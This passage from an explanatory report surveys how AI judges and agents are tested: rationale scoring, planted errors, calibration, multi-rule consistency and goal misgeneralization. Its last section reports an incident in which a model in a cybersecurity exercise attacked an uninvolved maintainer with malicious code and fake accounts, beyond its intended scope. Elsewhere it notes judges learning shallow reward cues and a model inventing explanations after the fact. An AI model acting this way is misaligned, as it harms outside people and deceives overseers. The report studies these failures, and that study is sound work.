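| Larger model, JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |

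Training on human reasons also made the judge's verdicts more accurate on benchmarks that don't score reasons. These gains are better evidence for the method than a rise in rationale consistency would be, since that training should make a judge's reasons more like human ones anyway.

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 before training to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under verdict-only training and fell below 0.1% under the combined reward. Wang and colleagues explain that checking the evidence takes a lot of work and adds little to a reward that depends only on the verdict, so the judge learns to rely on easier cues.

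On creative writing, the combined reward mainly prevented this decline. Rationale consistency was 0.24 before training, 0.17 after verdict-only training and 0.25 after combined training.

The team then used the larger judges as reward models to train another language model. On the creative-writing part of the Arena Hard v2 benchmark, that model scored 69.1% when trained with the combined judge and 62.0% when trained with the verdict-only judge. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference too small to be sure of. The advantage in creative writing may come from requests with several explicit requirements, such as a word limit, where responses can easily get high scores from a superficial judge.

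When training rewarded only the reasons, the judge learned to list reasons that matched the human points but gave verdicts that contradicted them. A student who gives the right reason with a wrong answer has usually made a slip, but here the training caused the mismatch, because the verdict no longer affected the reward.

The method is hard to use widely, mainly because it needs careful human explanations, which are expensive. A developer could ask a strong model to write them instead, but if even the best models recover only about 40% of the points in human explanations, a judge trained on model-written explanations might learn the wrong reasons.

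### Planted errors

A tester who puts an error into a response already knows the right reason for rejecting it. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 2,092 questions in medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a flawed version of the correct answer with one of four errors: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overly strong claim, or a missing qualification. Seven judges had to pick the better answer and explain their choice in two to four sentences.

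Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked the rationales behind correct verdicts. A rationale passed only if it identified the planted error, so general remarks about accuracy and complaints about other errors failed. This standard is strict, because GPT-4o could have introduced a second error by accident, and a judge that noticed only that one would fail despite giving a valid reason.

In a sample of 100 right verdicts from each judge, 622 of the 700 rationales passed. A human annotator reviewed all 78 that failed and thought 10 should have passed, mostly because the checker was too strict about missing qualifications. That leaves 68 false positives, or just under 10% of the sampled verdicts. The annotator could see the checker's decisions and may have been inclined to agree with them.

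The results changed when the researchers selected 245 harder questions, each of which at least one judge had got wrong. For each judge, they calculated the share of right verdicts that had a passing rationale, and the share of all verdicts that were right and had a passing rationale. GPT-4o-mini scored 75.0% on the first measure but only 20.3% on the second, because it rarely got the verdict right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 85.7% and 76.9%. The second measure, which is pair scoring, is more useful for choosing a judge, because a judge that is seldom right isn't much help even if it explains its few right verdicts well.

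The figures for hard questions are imprecise. GPT-4o-mini's 75.0% has a 95% interval from 25% to 100%, because it is based on a handful of rationales. Li and colleagues call the rationale scores exploratory and don't use them for a precise ranking.

Planted errors can also show what kind of mistake a judge tends to overlook. On a separate set of 139 hard questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy, at 76.3%, but it scored only 36.7% on the 30 questions with a missing qualification. Llama-3.3-70B did best on those, at 56.7%, but came third from last overall. Guessing would give 50%, so none of the judges clearly did better than chance at noticing what was missing, and some probably preferred the answer without the qualification. A likely reason is that a missing qualification leaves no sentence for the judge to object to. The hard set may also have encouraged this preference,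 because minor flaws had been added to the better answers and correct extra facts to the worse ones.

### Rationales for wrong verdicts

Many people who use AI judges read the rationale to decide whether to trust the verdict. This works only if rationales for wrong verdicts look worse than rationales for right ones. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using a benchmark of the same name with 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. A person judged each pair separately on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, each time choosing the better response or a tie and writing a reason.

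In one part of the study, annotators read the judges' rationales without seeing the responses or the original request, and guessed which verdict each rationale supported. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human choice, the annotators thought 87% of the rationales supported the judge's verdict and 2% supported the human choice. For most of the rest, they couldn't tell. The rationales for wrong verdicts were therefore usually coherent arguments for those verdicts.

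We would expect this from a judge with a consistent wrong idea, just as a student with a misconception often picks a wrong answer and a wrong reason that matches it. But it makes coherence almost useless for catching a judge's mistakes. Comparing the rationale with human reasons works somewhat better. By an automatic measure, rationales for wrong verdicts covered 21 to 23% of the human reasoning on average, compared with 36 to 39% for right verdicts, though Mikhailov and colleagues didn't check that measure against human judgment.

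"Wrong" here means disagreeing with one person's label. A reviewer checked the labels, but only one annotator labelled each pair, so the study didn't measure how often two annotators would have disagreed. Ties are a particular problem because people declared far more of them than the judges did. On safety, 95% of the human labels were ties. When a judge finds a small difference where a person sees none, the judge may be too sensitive, or the person may have missed something.

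Asking for a rationale didn't reliably improve the verdicts either. When the twelve judges rated all five criteria in one reply, giving reasons raised their average score by 1.4 points. Most of that gain came from three weak judges that had often failed to give a usable verdict, and six of the other nine scored lower. When the judges rated each criterion in a separate reply, giving reasons lowered the average by 1.5 points. A tester who adds a reason tier should therefore check whether it has changed the answers, as seeing a list of reasons did for some students.

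A panel of judges doesn't solve the problem. The five best judges agreed with one another more than with people, and on 8.9% of the judgments all five agreed on a verdict that differed from the human one. A majority vote among the five scored slightly below the best single judge.

Asking a judge to review its own reasons has a similar weakness. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to write answers and rationales of a specified kind, such as a right answer with a deliberately bad reason. Each model then judged in a second prompt whether its own work met the specification. On right answers with bad reasons, average agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a model disagreed, it may have failed to recognise a false positive it had written on purpose, or it may have written a good reason by mistake.

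Agreeing with itself more often wouldn't necessarily make a model safer. Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared the models on clinical cases in which doctors had confirmed AI errors. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of these errors. This is only a correlation across ten models, but a model that consistently applies a wrong idea will also consistently mark it correct when checking its own work.

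### Judges that grade reasoning

Judges also grade explanations written by students or other models. The judge then has to find the false positives in someone else's work, and a correct answer may mislead it. Imran and Bulathwela (2026) studied this in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, using 20,964 responses from Eedi, an online mathematics platform. Each response contained a student's answer to one of 15 multiple-choice questions and a short explanation, and experts had labelled the reasoning.

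One question asked for (−8) − (−5). A student might write that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer is −3 because there are negatives. That answer is right, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. Of the 343 right answers with flawed reasoning in the whole dataset, 138 came from this question and another 107 came from a question asking for A in A/10 = 9/15. Together they account for 71% of the cases, so a test writer could prevent most of them by choosing different numbers.

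Imran and Bulathwela mention students who cross-multiply on the fractions question without understanding proportions. Cross-multiplying is a valid method that will keep giving right answers, unlike the rule about negatives. Whether these students count as false positives depends on whether the teacher is testing the method or the understanding behind it.

The best detection rates came with many false alarms. In *The Correct Answer Trap*, a workshop paper from June, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) tested three models on 3,702 responses. BERT, a small and much older language model that they trained for the task, found 57% of the hidden misconceptions. It classified every wrong answer correctly, and its mistakes suggest that it had learned to treat a right answer as a sign of sound reasoning. Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, found 84%, but it also flagged 18% of the right answers that had sound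 reasoning.

The same shortcut seems to affect judges that grade models. In their other paper, Imran and Bulathwela tested Gemini 3 Flash on 400 flawed, model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. It found the flaw in 93.5% of the solutions with a wrong final answer and in 83% of those with a right one.

### How often an alert is right

Imran and Bulathwela report that an alert from Gemma 4 has only a 10.9% chance of being right, which they attribute to the rarity of hidden misconceptions (1.6% of all responses). But the detector is needed only for right answers, because the answer key already identifies the wrong ones. The base rate should therefore be the share of right answers that hide a misconception, which in the test set was 61 of 2,282, or 2.7%.

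Out of 1,000 right answers, about 27 would hide a misconception and Gemma 4 would find 22 of them. It would also flag 18% of the other 973, which is 175 false alarms. The chance that an alert is right is therefore

22/(22 + 175) ≈ 11%

The exact counts give 11.3%, so the published figure is about right, but the 1.6% base rate quoted with it is misleading. Combining that base rate with an 18% false-alarm rate on all the other responses would give only 7%.

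The same calculation for the other two models gives a different impression of what is possible:

| Model | Hidden misconceptions found | Sound answers flagged | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 35 of 61 | about 16 of 2,221 | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43 of 61 | about 198 of 2,221 | 18% |
| Gemma 4 | 51 of 61 | about 400 of 2,221 | 11% |

Imran and Bulathwela conclude that a simple detector can't work alone at any foreseeable accuracy, which seems too strong. BERT's alerts are right more than two-thirds of the time, though it misses over 40% of the cases. If Gemma 4 could keep its detection rate and flag only 2.3% of sound answers, half of its alerts would be right. The prompt also matters a lot. With the prompt in their other paper, Gemini 3 Flash found 51 of the 61 cases and misclassified only 6% of the sound answers. The paper reports 4.3 false alarms for each detection,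 but that figure seems to include students who got the answer wrong. Among right answers alone, the ratio would be about 2.6.

These results come from 15 questions, and two of them account for most of the hidden misconceptions. Alerts would be even less reliable on a question where no common mistake leads to the right answer. They would also become less reliable as the students, or the models whose work the judge grades, got better. If only 1% of right answers hid a misconception, less than 5% of Gemma 4's alerts would be correct, even though the detector had not changed.

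A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to another question. Imran and Bulathwela propose that the system respond to an alert by asking the student a similar problem on which the suspected rule gives a wrong answer, and call the teacher only if the student's answer supports the suspicion. They haven't tried this with students. Asking a language model a follow-up question takes almost no effort, so a tester can accept many false alarms to get a higher detection rate.

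Giving the judge an option for unclear cases also helps. The student explanations averaged only 16 words, and the prompt allowed a verdict of "needs clarification". Gemma 4 gave this verdict to seven of the ten hidden misconceptions that it didn't flag outright. For most of the unclear cases, the human experts couldn't name a specific misconception either.

### A judge's confidence as a reward

A judge can also report how confident it is, and a developer can use that confidence as the reward when training another model. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did this with a judge built by their company, FuturixAI. The judge reads a solution to a mathematics problem, without seeing the answer key, and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. They asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results so that the order wouldn't matter.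 They then corrected the probabilities with a formula fitted to 1,024 answers from other models.

They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, several times with different rewards and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Reward during training | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge with the same underlying model | 75.5% |
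| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The FuturixAI judge worked about as well as the answer key, and the random reward shows that training alone explains little of the gain. It is less clear that better calibration helped. The ordinary judge had received the same correction, but its calibration error on the answers produced during training was 0.141, compared with 0.074 for FuturixAI's judge. But the 1.3-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The researchers did each training run only once, and they were testing their own company's product.

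Calibration might matter less than expected, partly because the training algorithm samples eight answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a judge is overconfident by the same amount on all eight, the error cancels out. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones matters most. In 57% of the groups, the eight answers were all right or all wrong, so the judge had no right answers to separate from wrong ones.

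The judge's calibration also got worse on unfamiliar material. When the researchers trained only on problems that the small model usually failed, the judge gave the model's answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but 17% were. After this training, accuracy on MATH500 was 74.1%, compared with 75.3% after training on the same problems with the answer key. On code, answers that the judge rated above 90% before correction were right 74% of the time. The judge reads the code without running it, so it can easily miss a rare case where the program fails.

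Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested the judge's reasons, without using human explanations. They showed the judge 800 failed solutions and asked which step contained the first error. The small model then tried to finish each solution four times from just before that step and four times from just after it. If the step is the error, keeping it should make success less likely. The success rate fell from 13.3% to 6.9% when the solution kept the step the judge had flagged. With a randomly chosen step, it hardly changed (9.1% and 9.7%). This shows that the judge often flagged steps that made success less likely, though it doesn't prove that every flagged step was wrong. The method should work wherever a model can redo part of a task and the tester can check the result.

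### Judging many rules at once

Some judges decide whether a response breaks any of a long list of rules. A natural reason tier for them is a separate verdict on each rule. A response that breaks any one rule breaks the ruleset, so the overall verdict should follow from the separate ones.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that AI judges often give inconsistent verdicts when they see one rule alone and when they see it with others. They gave six judges 500 conversations and 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The assistant said it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, it found a violation.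 When it saw all the rules, it found none.

The overall verdict conflicted with the separate ones in roughly 10 to 30% of conversations when the ruleset had two rules, and in 40 to 80% when it had 57. Judges were nearly always more lenient when they saw the whole ruleset. The change affected both style rules, such as being concise, and rules that OpenAI gives the highest priority, such as trying to prevent imminent harm.

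The inconsistency would be hard to notice from the judge's own explanation. When a judge had to give a verdict on every rule in the same reply, these almost always agreed with its overall verdict. The conflict appeared only when the researchers asked about each rule in a separate conversation. Separate probes have the same advantage over a written rationale in tests of a model's knowledge.

Some of the increase with more rules would occur even if the judges weren't lenient. Suppose a judge looking at one rule at a time wrongly sees a violation in 2% of harmless conversations, independently for each rule. With 57 rules, it would flag at least one violation in 68% of those conversations (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). The leniency towards individual rules shows that this isn't the whole explanation, but not which verdict is right. The long ruleset may make the judge miss a real violation, or seeing a rule on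 its own may make it too quick to find one. Experts would have to label the conversations to find out.

Requiring the judge to go through the rules one by one reduced the inconsistency for three judges and increased it for two. Training worked better. Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma 4 when its overall verdict agreed with its verdicts on the individual rules, and its inconsistency rate on new conversations fell from 71% to 38%. The training changed 36% of its overall verdicts but only 4% of its verdicts on individual rules. If the verdicts on individual rules were too strict, the training made the overall verdicts too strict as well.

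Rewriting the rules can also help. An automated procedure produced two new versions of the ruleset that stated which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. With the same judge, these versions made 18% and 21% of the conversations newly consistent, and 4% newly inconsistent. A person still has to check such revisions, because an added exception could remove a conflict by permitting what the original rule was meant to forbid.

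## A worked example: two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose a company needs an AI judge to choose the better of two answers to everyday science questions. It tests two candidates, Judge A and Judge B, on the same 100 pairs of answers, and each gets 80 verdicts right. The judges and their results are invented.

### One item from the test

In one item, a user asks why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains. Both responses mention the lower air pressure there. Response 1 correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature, so the pasta needs a few more minutes, and ends with a tip to taste it before draining. Response 2 has a planted error, that water boils at a higher temperature and takes longer to reach it.

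The judge chooses a response and gives a confidence level from 1 to 3 for that choice. Only then does it see four reasons, so that the list can't influence the verdict:

- Response 2 is wrong about boiling, because lower pressure lowers the boiling point.
- Response 1 is more helpful, because it includes a tip.
- Response 1 is wrong about boiling, because lower pressure raises the boiling point.
- Response 2 is better, because it is shorter.

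The right pair is Response 1 with the first reason. Choosing Response 1 for its tip is a false positive, since the judge would presumably have chosen wrongly if the tip had been in the other response. Response 2 with the third reason suggests the judge has a wrong idea about pressure. Response 2 with the first reason suggests the judge mixed up the labels.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar format. Models see two designs for a machine-learning experiment, one with a planted flaw, and give their reasoning, a choice, and high, medium or low confidence. Reviewers with graduate training checked a sample of the items, and the researchers estimate that 86% of all the items are valid. Among the reviewed items that all three of the strongest models missed, only 66% were valid. A test's author should therefore start by rereading the items that good judges get wrong.

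### Scoring the 100 items

| Verdict | Reason | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 35 |
| Wrong | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18 | 18 |

Under pair scoring, A gets 70 and B gets 45, but B's score may still overstate how often it noticed the error. Two of the four reasons fit each verdict, so a judge that reaches the right verdict without noticing the error has an even chance of picking the right reason. If both judges picked at random in such cases, we would expect one lucky right reason for every wrong reason given with a right verdict. A would then have noticed the error in about 70 − 10 = 60 items, and B in only 45 − 35 = 10. A judge that always prefers tips wouldn't pick at random, so B's true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 45. A longer list of reasons would narrow that range.

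The confidence levels earn certainty-based marks: 1, 2 or 3 for a right verdict and 0, −2 or −6 for a wrong one.

| Confidence level | A: right / wrong | A: marks | B: right / wrong | B: marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 / 2 | 180 − 12 = 168 | 80 / 20 | 240 − 120 = 120 |
| 2 | 15 / 6 | 30 − 12 = 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 / 12 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Total | 80 / 20 | 191 | 80 / 20 | 120 |

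B always chooses level 3 and scores 120, the most it could get by using a single level with 80% of its verdicts right. A gets 71 more marks from the same number of right verdicts because its levels separate the right verdicts from the wrong ones.

A was right on only 5 of its 17 level 1 verdicts, though even a judge that guesses between two responses should be right about half the time. Guessing would produce a result that low about 7% of the time, so A's result may be bad luck. If the pattern continued over more items, the company could improve A's accuracy by reversing its level 1 verdicts.

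### Adding a rating for the reason

Counting level 3 as "sure" gives a diagnosis for each item. The table also shows what might happen if the judges rated their confidence in the reason too, and only items rated 3 on both counted as sure.

| Diagnosis | A: verdict rating only | A: both ratings | B: verdict rating only | B: both ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 57 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| False positive | 3 | 1 | 35 | 10 |
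| False negative | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Misconception | 2 | 2 | 18 | 9 |
| Lack of knowledge | 38 | 47 | 0 | 40 |

With one rating, B has no items in the lack-of-knowledge row, but only because it never reports low confidence. A has 38 items in that row, including 13 on which both the verdict and the reason were right.

The second rating changes B's results much more than A's. B is unsure of its reason on 40 items, which include 25 of its 35 false positives, so someone who read only those 40 reasons would find most of the bad ones. The rating is less useful for finding wrong verdicts, because B's verdict is right on 50 of the 60 items where it is sure of both parts (83%), hardly better than its overall 80%.

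If B also gave every reason the top rating, the second rating would change nothing. This can happen with real models. In the test by Ebadian and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported high confidence on every item.

### What each number tells a user

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, which show roughly how far each result could be from the judge's true performance on items of this kind.

| Result | Judge A | Judge B | What it helps a user decide |
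|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 80% (71 to 87) | 80% (71 to 87) | Whether to accept every verdict unchecked |
| Right verdict and right reason | 70% (60 to 78) | 45% (36 to 55) | Whether to rely on the reasons, or on the verdicts when the material changes |
| Verdicts at level 3 | 62 | 100 | How many verdicts would be left to check |
| Share of level 3 verdicts that are right | 97% (89 to 99) | 80% (71 to 87) | Whether to leave the sure verdicts unchecked |
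| Certainty-based marks | 191 (155 to 227) | 120 (49 to 191) | Whether the confidence levels are informative |

Suppose the company can pay someone to check 38 verdicts. With A, that person checks the 38 below level 3 and corrects the 18 errors among them, which leaves 98 of the 100 verdicts right. B's levels don't help in choosing what to check, so the person might as well pick 38 at random. Those would contain about 8 of B's 20 errors, and correcting them would leave about 88 verdicts right.

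A judge's reasons matter more when the material it judges changes. Suppose B's 35 false positives all came from a preference for practical tips, and the company's next model puts tips in its worse answers. Those 35 verdicts would become wrong, and B's accuracy would fall to 45%. Even if all ten of A's false positives became wrong too, its accuracy would still be 70%.

A user should also read the confident errors, 2 for A and 20 for B. If most of B's errors are about pressure and boiling, the company could stop using B for that topic. If the errors have nothing in common, B may just be overconfident, and "misconception" is probably the wrong word for the 18 classified that way.

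### Intervals and the number of items

The intervals for percentages in the table come from Wilson's formula. For a proportion p measured on n items, with z = 1.96, the limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) notes that this formula stays accurate for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1, where the simplest formula doesn't. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends it after simulating tests of 15 to 100 items. Arawjo advises against the popular bootstrap method, which resamples the test's own results, because its intervals were usually too narrow below 100 items.

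*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide from ISED, recommends intervals for almost all AI evaluations. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval of 74% to 89%, so it may be no worse than one that gets 87. But comparing separate intervals is crude when both judges saw the same items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference in scores on each item, which removes much of the noise from some items being harder than others.

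Suppose A alone gets both the verdict and the reason right on 35 items, and B alone does on 10. The difference is 25 points, with an interval of about 12 to 37. If the judges were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. For verdicts alone, suppose each judge is right on 12 items that the other gets wrong. The difference is zero, but its interval runs from about −10 to +10 points, so the test doesn't establish that the two judges are equally accurate.

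*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference a test can reliably detect:

smallest difference = 2.802 × √(d/n)

Here d is the share of items on which exactly one judge is right. The constant allows a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and gives an 80% chance of finding one that does. With d = 24%, as for the verdicts, 100 items can reliably detect a difference of only about 14 points. Solving for n gives the approximate number of items needed:

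| Difference to detect | Exactly one judge right on 24% of items | Exactly one judge right on 45% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 190 | 350 |
| 5 points | 750 | 1,400 |
| 3 points | 2,100 | 3,900 |

About 60 items would be enough to detect the 25-point gap in right pairs. Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example that needs 969 to detect a 3-point difference. The table's figure is higher because Miller's example assumes less noise in each answer.

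Splitting results into groups soon makes the samples too small. On hard items, Li and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a supporting reason for 83% of its correct verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 44%. The intervals overlap (50 to 100% and 11 to 78%), so the true difference could be small. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, labels any group of fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample" and gives only an interval. Judge A's 17 verdicts at level 1 would fall under that rule.

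### Changing the order, the wording and the run

The company should show every pair in both orders and give credit only if the judge is right both times. Suppose B gets 80 right in each order but only 65 in both. Then in each order, 15 of its 80 right verdicts depended on which response came first. Under this rule, a judge that guesses scores 25% instead of 50%.

Real judges can be very sensitive to order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models and found that 25% to 76% of their judgments were inconsistent when the answers swapped places. Larger models have this problem too. In the test by Ebadian and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on about 66% of single presentations, but it got only 43% of pairs right in both orders. When it was right in just one order, its reasoning still identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. A judge can therefore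 give the right verdict for the right reason and still change it when the order changes, so the company should also check the pair score in both orders. Several models were also less confident when the sound design came second, even on items they got right in both orders.

Testers should record the verdict only after the judge finishes its answer. Some save time by reading it from the probabilities of the judge's first token. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) looked at 924 pairs where the judge didn't open with a verdict. They found that 89.7% of verdicts read from the first token changed with the order of the pair, compared with 47.5% of those read from the finished answer.

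To test the effect of rewording, the company can write the instructions in two or three equivalent ways. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording reduced the agreement between verdicts on all four of its tasks across 25 judges. It recommends comparing a judge's agreement after rewording with its agreement when the identical prompt is repeated. If B repeats 95% of its verdicts on an identical prompt and 88% after rewording, the wording accounts for 7 of the 12 points of inconsistency.

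How much it matters to repeat a judgment depends on the judge and the task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases eight times each and was unanimous on 91% of them. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had older judges rate the same material three times. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 scored only 0.27 for agreement with itself, on a scale where researchers usually want at least 0.8.

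Repetition also makes a comparison more precise. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Most of the remaining noise comes from the choice of questions, and only adding more questions can reduce it. For the same reason, 100 pairs shown in two orders still count as 100 items in the calculation of a confidence interval.

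A judge can pass all these checks and still be wrong. If B always prefers the response with a tip, changing the order or repeating the question won't change its verdict, but moving the tip to the other response will.

### A table or a single score

A single total can give the same score to judges that need different treatment. Suppose a third judge gave the same verdicts and reasons as B but always chose level 2. It would also get 120 marks (160 − 40), but none of its verdicts would count as sure, so all 100 items would move to "lack of knowledge". Pair scoring has the same weakness, because a judge with only 70 right verdicts, all for the right reason, would tie with A even though it got 30 verdicts wrong and A got only 20 wrong.

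*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a more serious case. A system for classifying faces as male or female was 90% accurate overall, but it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Readers could not have seen this difference from the overall accuracy. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that combining results is harmless only if it preserves the distinctions that later decisions need. The person who publishes a judge's score usually can't foresee all those decisions.

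A table also has drawbacks. Readers can pick the row that suits them, and with enough rows some differences will appear by chance. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important breakdowns in advance where possible and correcting for the number of comparisons.

Sometimes a company needs a single number, for example when software has to choose a judge automatically. That number should match how the verdicts will be used. If nobody will check the verdicts or read the reasons, accuracy in both orders is a sensible choice. If people will rely on the reasons, the share of right pairs is better. If people will check the unsure verdicts, the company should estimate how many errors would remain after checking, which in this example is 2 for A and about 12 for B.

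Publishing the result for every item lets other users calculate the number they need. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. For this test, the file would need only 100 rows per judge, each with the verdict, the reason, the confidence level and the order of the responses.

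## Testing AI policies: whether the right action has the right reason

Unlike a judge, which gives its verdict in words and often with a rationale, a policy answers with an action and may give no reason. A policy that plays a video game only presses buttons, so a tester can't ask it to explain itself. An *agent* built on a language model, which carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, can explain what it did, but it may make up the explanation afterwards, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1. Actions also come in long sequences, so one early mistake can change every situation the agent meets later, and some actions can't be undone.

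### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Only the coin earned a reward, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies competently but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

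Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent's abilities carry over to the new levels but its goal doesn't. It resembles a misconception, while an agent that got stuck or wandered about would be more like a student who lacks knowledge. To tell the two apart, they calculated how probable an agent's path would be for a program pursuing some goal and for one with no goal. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 99.99% chance of being goal-directed, and one that got stuck had a 7% chance.

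Success with a moved coin can still be luck, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Suppose an agent that heads for the coin gets it in 95% of levels, an agent that ignores the coin gets it in 55%, and the tester thinks the agent being tested is equally likely to be either kind. If the agent gets the coin in one level, the chance that it was heading for the coin rises from 50% to 63%. If it misses, the chance falls to 10%. A success is therefore weak evidence, about as weak as a right answer to the question about the car and the truck.

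### Situations that separate reasons

A better test puts the coin where an agent that ignores it would never touch it. More generally, the tester lists the reasons that could explain the policy's behaviour, works out which action each one predicts, and looks for situations where the predictions differ. The training levels provided no such situation because every plausible reason predicted that the agent would go to the same place.

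| Situation | If the agent heads for the coin | If it heads for the wall | If it just moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, as in training | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end |
| Coin well off the usual route | Goes to the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the end |
| End wall that the agent can pass through | Goes to the coin, wherever it is | Stops at the wall | Passes through the wall |

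Langosco and colleagues tested an agent with a wall like the one in the last row. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, so it had learned to move right. But the *critic*, which estimates how good each situation is and helps train the policy, gave its highest values just before the wall, so the critic and the policy had learned different things.

This method can rule out only the reasons the tester thought of, just as a reason tier can list only the wrong ideas its author knows about. The tester also has to decide which reason is right. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to follow colour or shape, and the training was consistent with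 either.

Situations in which different reasons lead to different actions are also useful in training. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at finding it away from its usual place. Another paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in a new level.

### Three reason tiers for a language-model agent

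Suppose a company uses an agent to free up disk space, and a rule forbids it from deleting another team's files. In a test, the agent leaves another team's folder alone. It may have followed the rule, or the folder may have been locked.

| Reason tier | What the tester does | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which rule applies | Describes the folder in a separate conversation and asks whether deleting it is allowed | Easy to mark | The agent may know the rule and not use it |
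| Ask for the reason before the action | Has the agent explain its choice before it acts | The reason can still affect the choice | The agent may justify what it would have done anyway, or be more careful than usual |
| Vary the one fact that should matter | Changes who owns the folder and nothing else | Doesn't depend on the agent's explanation | Takes many runs, and the agent has to notice the change |

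If the agent deletes the folder in 95% of runs when its own team owns it and in 5% when another team does, ownership clearly affects its choice. If the two rates are equal, ownership doesn't affect its choice, whatever it writes about the rule. The tester should also vary a fact that shouldn't matter, such as the lock. An agent that deletes the other team's folder once it is unlocked was a false positive in the original test.

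### Replaying a real attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, investigated a much more serious case. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 cybersecurity exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked someone uninvolved in the exercise. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs.

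During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. If that belief was the reason for the attack, correcting it should stop the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using a simulation without internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed wording that described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

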